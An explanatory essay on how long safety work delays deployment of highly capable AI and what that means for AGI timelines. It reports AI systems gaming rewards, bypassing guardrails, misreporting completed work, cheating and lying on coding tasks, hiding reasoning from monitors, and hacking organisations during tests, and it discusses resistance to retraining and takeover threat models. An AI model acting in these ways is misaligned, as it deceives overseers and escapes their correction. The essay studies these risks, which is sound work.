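# How long it takes to make a highly capable AI system safe enough to deploy, and what that does to AGI timelines

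## What happens between training a model and deploying it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Definitions vary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the developer Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

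Forecasts of AGI, or timelines, usually predict when such a system will exist. Deployment, which means putting a trained model to use, can come much later. In between, the developer tries to make the model dependable, stop people from using it to do harm, and check that it does what the developer intends. The safety delay is the time between when a model is capable enough to be useful and when its developer judges it safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 is a small example. Its training ended in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, according to *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing from the law firm MoFo.

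### From base model to general release

Training a language model starts with pre-training, in which software adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of internal numbers, until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model has broad abilities but is awkward to use. OpenAI found that even expert testers struggled to get the behaviour they wanted from GPT-4's base model. Some safety work happens before pre-training, such as when OpenAI reduced the amount of certain unwanted content, including erotic text, in the training data.

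Further training then makes the model useful and obedient. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers use the same stage to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. They also train models by trial and error on tasks, rewarding them for passing tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that this technique drives much of the recent gain in ability, but that more capable models also get better at gaming the reward, sometimes by bypassing a safety guardrail. This training can therefore add to the safety work that has to follow.

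The developer next tests the model for dangerous capabilities. In the procedure Shah and colleagues describe, the developer picks tasks that stand in for a serious harm, decides in advance what score would signal danger, and runs the model on the tasks. A low score supports the argument that the model is too weak to do the harm and so needs no special protection. In one such test, the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

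In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers act as attackers. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to law, to probe GPT-4 for faults in several rounds, and added new fixes between rounds. Because a real attacker may put in far more effort than a hired tester, Shah and colleagues want to give testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the defences or a deliberately weakened version of them. They also want the testers to be separate from the team that built the defences, because people on the same team may share blind spots.

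The developer also adds safeguards around the model: classifiers (programs that score text for danger), account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Several layers are necessary because no single one is reliable. OpenAI called its measures for GPT-4 "limited" and "brittle in some cases". It described its preparations as interrelated steps of evaluating the model, changing it, and changing the system around it. After a bad result at any step, the developer returns to an earlier one.

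Deployment has three levels, each giving more people access to the model. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use it, for instance to write code or do AI research. Limited release opens it to selected customers, and general release opens it to everyone. A model can do damage even before internal deployment, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026. In one, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, which staff discovered when they reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs.

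Developers have therefore begun to add checks before internal use as well. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would require companies to assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and would let regulators block either step (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

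Some models may never be released to the public. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* describes an intermediate option of releasing models to a limited group of enterprise and research users. A forecast of when AGI will be "deployed" can therefore refer to the date of internal use, limited release or public release, possibly years apart. A human-level system might be speeding up research inside one company while the public has no access to it.

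### What can hold up a release

Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly, including on unusual inputs and over long tasks. A familiar failure in language models is hallucination, which means confidently stating something false. On OpenAI's internal tests, the launch version of GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, the best earlier model, at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented additions to a text it had to work from. OpenAI released GPT-4 even though it still hallucinated, and advised users in the technical report to take care wherever reliability matters (OpenAI, 2023).

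A warning of that kind is workable for a chatbot, because a person can read the answer before acting on it, but much less workable for a system that acts by itself. Even with chatbots, OpenAI noted that people check less as they come to trust a model, so the remaining errors can become more dangerous. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid, lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, and overloads the line until it burns out. The example involves no attack on the grid and no bad aim in the agent, but a real grid operator would still have good reason to refuse such a system until it made fewer errors.

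Misuse safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model to do serious harm, such as helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure. A competent, obedient model can serve malicious users as well as honest ones, so even an accurate and well-behaved model may have to wait for its safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic put the general release of some newer models on hold until its misuse classifiers improved, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise scornful of the company's announcements. Until safeguards are ready, developers usually limit the release, because they can vet a few hundred customers more easily than they can police millions.

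Alignment is whether a system pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. In September 2026, alignment problems led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without human help. But it was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also worse at asking permission before going ahead, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

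Beaumont calls this a delay, while Zeff calls it a cancellation, with the safety effort going into later models instead. If the model was cancelled, it has no release date, so the months between training and deployment can't be counted.

Alignment and reliability overlap in practice, and Jain described GPT-6.1 Astra as not reliable enough to release safely. Shah and colleagues separate alignment failures from mistakes by what the system knows, in a very broad sense of the word. A failure is one of alignment if the system knows that its developer does not intend the harm, and a mistake if it does not know that harm will follow, as with the overloaded power line. The distinction affects how long the repair takes. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to cut the risk from mistakes drastically, but a misaligned system is in effect an adversary, so its good conduct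 in a test is weaker evidence that it is safe.

Developers secure a model's weights against theft because a thief who copies them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's classifiers, monitoring and access limits. The weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, so a developer has a reason to delay training until its defences are ready. In its October 2026 share prospectus, quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pre-training a new base model "for more than a month" to strengthen its protection against theft. Amodei later said the delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January, and was also meant to improve alignment. Such a delay pushes back the release, but the time from the end of training to launch doesn't include it because it happens before training begins.

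### Why the safety delay is a wild card

This section examines the claim that the safety delay for a human-level system is very uncertain, and that the release standard will be much higher than for current models. The release standard, or "bar", is the level of reliability and safety that a developer, customer or government requires before deployment.

Even people who have thought about the problem at length are very uncertain how hard it is. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how the arrival of AI at about the human level might go well, says it is plausible that aligning such systems is easy or even trivial, but also plausible that it is "fiendishly hard". A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously cannot give a narrow range for how long the work will take.

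Developers' safety policies already set a higher standard for more capable systems, requiring stronger protections when a model reaches a capability threshold, a named level of dangerous ability. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder the further a system's ability exceeds its overseer's, and one researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Success with today's models may therefore be little evidence of success with later ones. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but finds no explanation in Amodei's essay for his belief that companies can build AI safely.

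How long a developer waits to deploy a model depends on both how high the safety standard is and how hard it is to meet. A developer could meet a demanding standard quickly if the work turns out to be easy. If competition pushes the standard down, difficult work might cause no delay, because developers would deploy without finishing it.

The safety delay could therefore move the forecast date a great deal, and forecasters have no trend from which to estimate it. By contrast, compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), spending and benchmark scores have measured growth rates that forecasters can extend. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates this method with the work of the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much compute a transformative AI system would need, partly by analogy with biology, and then extrapolated past progress to project when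 developers would reach that amount. Such an estimate may be badly wrong, but it starts from measured quantities.

Nobody has yet made a human-level system safe, so there is no past case on which to base an estimate. Earlier releases provide figures for the delay, in days and months, but those systems were weaker and had to meet a lower standard. There is also no agreed measure of progress. Red teaming can quantify how hard it is to get a dangerous answer out of a model, but Shah and colleagues say that relating this number to the overall risk needs more research. Reliability in the open world is hard to measure too. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the other speaker points out that there are few good tests of how well training carries over to messy real tasks, because building one requires knowing what the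 model was trained on, and outsiders don't have that information.

Alignment may be the hardest property to measure. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning, or produced a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If that is right, a lower rate of bad behaviour in tests could mean either that models are behaving better or that they are hiding bad behaviour better, and testers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

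The length of the delay also depends on decisions the developer has yet to make. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur, which could shorten the work. It has also raised the standard it must meet before training its next generation of models, adding to the time needed. And as Tech Trenches complains, the company alone decides when the work is ready.

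### Four views of the delay

Safety work might add only months if what remains is mostly careful engineering. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that the right choices can make its risks very small.

Alignment might instead add years or decades if it exposes deep faults in the design. According to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about alignment, expect the first AGI developers to face many problems that force them to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system.

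Others think reliability will be the slowest part, because a system can work most of the time long before anyone can depend on it. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argues that "mostly reliable" is not enough, since nobody would get into a self-driving car that was only 90 percent accurate.

The remaining view is that there will be little or no delay, because developers will deploy before the safety work is done. Employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a developer that waits much longer may fall behind.

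## The view that safety work adds only months

The delay can last only months even if alignment is hard, provided the developer finishes most of the safety work before the model is capable enough to be useful. If the work takes two years and the developer starts twenty months before the system reaches human level, the safety delay is four months. People who expect a short delay think the work can overlap with development in this way because developers can test each method on weaker models while they prepare the next one.

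Amodei defends the premise behind this view, but forecasters have to estimate the number of months themselves. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. thezvi calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, meaning that good practice and moderate caution reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the theory is right, the remaining work resembles quality control, and more staff and computing power should speed it up. People who expect a delay of years doubt that anyone can speed up the research that much.

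Today's models do respond to alignment training, which gives some support to the view that safety work adds only months. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models with about half an hour of training each. But alignment training is still far from fully effective, as shown by developers' own tests on much larger models, which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder, which is a bad sign for future systems that will work on even harder tasks.

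### Commercial incentives

A company that pays for a coding agent wants it to do the assigned task, leave other files alone, and report honestly whether the work is finished. Developers lose sales if their agents fail at this, so they have a commercial reason to do much of the alignment work even if they care nothing for safety. The faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, such as misreporting what it had done, would have annoyed customers as well as worried a safety team.

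Some optimists think alignment will come largely by default, as a by-product of making models useful. One argument is that developers of very capable systems have to work out how to train models on tasks too hard for people to check anyway. They can use the same method to train for honesty and obedience on those tasks, and if they don't find one, their models will stay less capable and so less dangerous. Either way, there is no long period in which a model is highly capable but nobody knows how to align it.

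The weak point of this argument is that a model might become very capable without anyone solving the problem. It could learn on tasks that people can check and carry the ability over to tasks they can't, as human experts often do. It could also learn from flawed feedback that sometimes rewards cheating but still teaches the skill. And a model that can follow instructions on a hard task may still not follow them. Developers who want useful models will probably make them behave well on average, but the safety case for a human-level system also has to cover its worst behaviour.

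Amodei thinks that market-like forces also spread good practice between companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers. If the effect is strong enough, a developer that spends extra months on safety loses less ground, because its rivals are pressed to do the same. Amodei concedes that commercial competition can also cause a race to the bottom, and that a company that leads the field in order to influence it also speeds it up. thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races at once, towards standards he considers "woefully inadequate".

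Commercial pressure works best at getting companies to fix faults that customers notice. It is much weaker for rare faults that might not appear for years but would do enormous damage, mostly to people outside the company. In software security, many companies long did just enough to keep their products from being obviously broken, and Microsoft made security its highest priority only in 2002, after some very public failures. So even people who are optimistic about the technical problem may expect the market to invest too little in safety. If customers pay only to fix the faults they notice and nobody funds the rest, a model could look ready to deploy well before it is safe.

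### Learning from staged release

Developers can also learn from releases. A limited release exposes a model to requests that no internal tester thought of, and the developer can fix the faults these reveal before widening access. Wider releases can work this way too, if the developer reacts quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Testing before the launch had not stopped the update, but users soon complained, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

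On this view, alignment will improve the way iPhone security has. Successive generations of the iPhone have become harder to break into, although Apple never had a proof that any of them was secure. AI developers will never get a guarantee either, but failures will become rarer, and the outcome depends on whether they become rarer faster than the stakes rise.

Staged release moves part of the safety work from before the first release to after it. The first customers get the model sooner, and the developer learns from them before releasing it generally or allowing its use in something like a power grid. A developer that keeps its best models for internal use gets none of this outside evidence.

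The method depends on people being able to notice mistakes and recover from them. Both conditions mostly hold at present because a chatbot or coding agent usually gives its output to a person who takes responsibility for it. They hold less well once agents act on their own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an over-optimistic judgement about a very powerful system could lead people to deploy it before anyone found the error, which could be catastrophic. Partial success is a particular danger because a model aligned well enough to pass its tests and earn money might still have rare faults that appear only after millions of people depend on it.

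### The plan to have AI do the safety work

If AI systems can do alignment research, the work might take far fewer months than it would take people. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment in July 2023 to pursue this approach, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human-level ability, then run it on a very large amount of compute. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

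The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic.

This history is weak evidence about whether four years was a realistic target, because the team broke up long before its July 2027 deadline. It is better evidence about the assumption that safety work runs alongside capabilities work, which holds only while the company keeps funding both. OpenAI still wants to automate research, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it aims to have by March 2028 an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

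### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, published an experiment that directly tested the idea on only ten alignment failures. They chose failures that other researchers had studied widely and that a deployed model might plausibly show.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
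| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States under pressure something it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
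| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Each automated researcher was an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. It read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude then read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the method passed, the agent trained a small target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could build on one another's results.

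Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark (a standard test with a score):

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. The geometric mean multiplies the shares together before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

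The agents improved the score on all ten failures. Models trained with their top methods also beat the untrained model for all ten on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

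For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea and scored it on the same tests. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

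Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores also overstates the agents' result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for lost abilities and scored above zero, and I suspect most first drafts of a training method would do badly without a trial run. Chen and colleagues also accept that researchers at leading developers, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas. They take the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

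A smaller experiment is more relevant to the safety delay because a weaker model helped align a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. If this carried over to a human-level system, a stage of alignment training could take days. However, Sonnet 5 was working directly on the audit that supplied the final score, and the audit covered only those ten failures. The team also did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

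Agents have done worse on research with no score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Chen and colleagues used. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Two cases are too few to say how often agents fail at open-ended research, but a plausible explanation for the contrast is that Chen's agents had a score that showed whether each attempt had helped, while Kirgis's had to judge what would make a good answer.

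### Why alignment results are hard to check

Much alignment research is closer to the open-ended kind. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next one is safe. They argue that the agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if none of them sabotages the work and a solution exists.

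Researchers cannot directly measure whether a powerful system would cause a catastrophe, because they cannot put it in a position to cause one and see what it does. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

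People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI agents to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The remaining errors may also be ones that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so reviewers might not look for them. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

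Combining many results is another source of error. Suppose three tests each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If they share a blind spot, it could be as high as one in ten. Agents built from the same model share weights and training data, so a hundred studies by such agents may provide much weaker evidence than a hundred by separate teams.

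Chen's team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), even though the experiment was tightly controlled. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, which suggests that the controls worked. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also limit their claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure, because the agents need a benchmark to improve against.

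Even if automation made safety evidence quick to produce, judging that evidence could still be slow. A developer with ten thousand automated studies would still need people, or AI systems it had good reason to trust, to decide whether the studies justified a release. Skipping that step would shorten the delay, but the system might not be safe.

### The same help speeds up capabilities

AI that helps with safety research also helps developers build more capable models, and capabilities research is easier to automate. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, a capabilities researcher can usually train a model, measure its performance, change the training and try again. An alignment researcher rarely has such a clear measure of whether a change worked.

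The best outside evidence on the speed of capabilities work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

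The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025 and found the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure too is very uncertain.

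Employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR gave these estimates little weight because staff put little effort into answering the informal polls, and because speeding up an individual does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

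The twofold estimate has its own weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which would make the later rate look fast by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. The estimate could also be too low, for reasons such as further automation of research tasks.

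Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. I treat "faster than before" as fairly well supported and "twice as fast" as a rough central guess.

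The delay depends on whether safety work speeds up as much as capabilities work. Suppose a new generation of models takes a year to build, and the safety work for it, done in parallel, also takes a year. If AI doubles the speed of both, each takes six months and there is still no delay. If it doubles only the speed of capabilities work, the new model arrives after six months with half the safety work left to do. The developer must then wait another six months or deploy the model with its safety work unfinished. METR measured only capabilities work, and nobody has a comparable figure for safety work.

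Chen and colleagues warn that alignment research may fall behind in this way. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and researchers would need many runs of that length to observe them reliably. More AI researchers could do these runs in parallel, but each would still take days. The team suggests training models to predict which methods will work, so that developers run the long experiments only on the most promising ones.

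Faster progress also leaves less time to settle disagreements about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's 15 July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. By the time METR published this view on 5 November, almost four months later, Anthropic had finished training newer models.

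## The view that safety work adds years or decades

People who expect a delay of years or decades doubt that developers can do most of the safety work on weaker models, or that more staff and computing power will speed up the rest. Yudkowsky (2017) made an early version of this case in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the explainer website Arbital.

### What a careful project has to do

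Yudkowsky compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and computing power. One cuts every possible corner and builds a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people, without aligning it. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to have a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system. He claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project takes T years, then:

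extra time ≥ the smaller of (0.5 × T) and 2 years

Yudkowsky's claim implies at least six extra months for a project that would otherwise take one year, and at least two extra years for one that would otherwise take four years or more. These are minimums, so the claim is compatible with a delay of months or decades. He also sets a low standard for the careful project, which could meet it and still fail almost three times in four. A developer that wanted better odds would presumably need longer.

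Part of the extra time goes into building components that the careless project leaves out. The careful project needs tools for seeing how the system reaches its decisions and for monitoring what it does. It might also build a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the main one. Its engineers have to test each component, then test the whole system for longer.

The careful project also has to give up some shortcuts. Its rival can let the system improve itself freely and can use huge neural networks that nobody understands wherever they would help. The careful project would allow self-improvement only in small parts of the system and would insist on understanding any part it had to trust. People would have to approve the system's major actions, so it could act only as fast as they could review them. When something strange happened, the team would stop to find the cause, while the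 rival might try patches until the system ran again.

Yudkowsky supports the 50% figure with comparisons to other kinds of engineering. He says that NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line, and that space probes need extra checks because nobody can repair them after launch. He also thinks people underestimate delays. He recalls an experiment in which students gave much the same estimates for the best case and the average case, and the actual outcome was usually slightly worse than their worst-case estimate.

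The comparisons make it plausible that a safe system takes much more work, but it may not take proportionally longer, because a team with 100 times the budget can do many of its reviews at once. Yudkowsky was also imagining a system that programmers assemble from parts. Today's developers train one large network whose workings they mostly don't understand, which is the kind of component he wanted to keep out of any position of trust. Some of his precautions have modern equivalents, such as the classifiers and monitors around a model. But a developer that followed his rule about opaque networks would have to start again from a different design, which could take far longer than two years.

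### Research that more people cannot speed up

A developer can build monitoring tools faster by hiring more people. But Nate Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* that some alignment research has to happen one step after another, so extra people do little to speed it up. He calls the time this takes serial time.

He illustrates the idea with invented numbers. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in. If 10,000 researchers could share all the work evenly, they would finish in about five weeks, but the long pieces mean they need at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away and someone brings it forward by two years, there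 is no longer enough time to finish the long pieces, even if the faster progress somehow completes all 900 person-years of the other research.

Soares thinks many people can study the behaviour of existing models in parallel, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is slower. He compares it to Einstein's development of general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have done without years of reworking the basic ideas. A field can also build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation of researchers replaces those concepts. If alignment needs three such replacements, he thinks five years will probably be too few. He has also noticed that talented newcomers tend to start their own research directions, so a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time.

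One commenter on the post objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics or theory. The commenter argued that engineering is easier to divide up, which is why technology can advance so quickly in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, but that many engineers could help build one once someone works that out.

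A different objection is that developers may never need the theory. They might get by with methods that work on current systems although nobody can fully explain why. If these methods always stay ahead of the next generation of models, each aligned generation can help extend them to the following one. The commenter who proposed this called it "alignment escape velocity", and noted that it probably requires developers to agree not to build anything they can't yet align.

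Soares's 25 years are also years of human thought. An automated researcher that did the same thinking ten times as fast would finish in two and a half years, so automation could shorten even the serial part of the work. This depends on whether AI can find new concepts, which is much harder to test than whether it can find a training method that raises a score.

### Having to succeed on the first critical try

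Yudkowsky and Soares work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI argues that developers cannot learn to align a superintelligence by trial and error.

When a chatbot misbehaves, its developer can retrain it and try again, because the chatbot cannot prevent this. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist retraining, since changing its goal would make it less likely to achieve its current one. By MIRI's definition, it would also be much better than people at science, business and war. The "first critical try" is the first time developers build a system that could win a conflict with humanity. If they get its goals wrong, humanity may not survive to learn from the mistake.

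MIRI thinks many of the important problems do not appear in the weaker systems that developers can practise on. It compares relying on such practice to deciding whether to trust someone with great power by watching how they use power in a board game, when they know you are watching. A system with no real chance of taking control is in a very different position from one that has such a chance. Soares also expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's general abilities suddenly improve without an equal improvement in its alignment. Many of the safety properties that developers had established would then break.

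If trial and error fails at the most dangerous point, developers need a theory that predicts how a system trained in one situation will behave in a very different one. MIRI says researchers are nowhere near having such a theory and could fully test it only once, on the real system. The expected delay is long because Soares thinks theoretical research takes the most serial time. MIRI says aligning a superintelligence could easily take "multiple generations of researchers".

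That estimate may not apply to a human-level system, which might be much easier to align. MIRI expects human-level systems to lead quickly to superintelligence, partly because they could help improve AI. It points out that in the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. If general ability advances as abruptly, a developer that uses a human-level system for AI research will soon have to align a superintelligence. If systems instead stay near human level for several years, developers could deploy them and keep correcting them, and the delay of generations would apply only to their successors.

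Yudkowsky reaches his conclusion even though *AGI Ruin* asks only for a significant chance that somebody survives and says that alignment is possible in principle. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody is working on the parts of the problem that matter most. He denies that he is pessimistic because the technical problem is extraordinarily hard. On his account, more people working on those parts now could help finish the work sooner, though they could not shorten the steps that must be done in sequence.

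### The case for a long halt

MIRI thinks developers will probably build a superintelligence long before anyone can align it. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at over 90% unless governments intervene aggressively, and they want a worldwide ban on building such a system until researchers know how to align it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, describes how such a ban could work.

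The United States and China would lead a group of countries that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

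The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could match today's results after five years with 1/243 of the computation, and a limit on the size of training runs would no longer hold them back.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but worry that this would not be enough. They suggest that the halt might end once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree on which methods work. They also want time to prepare for mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power, which could take years even if alignment were easy. They doubt that automated alignment research would make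 a short halt sufficient, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to rely on.

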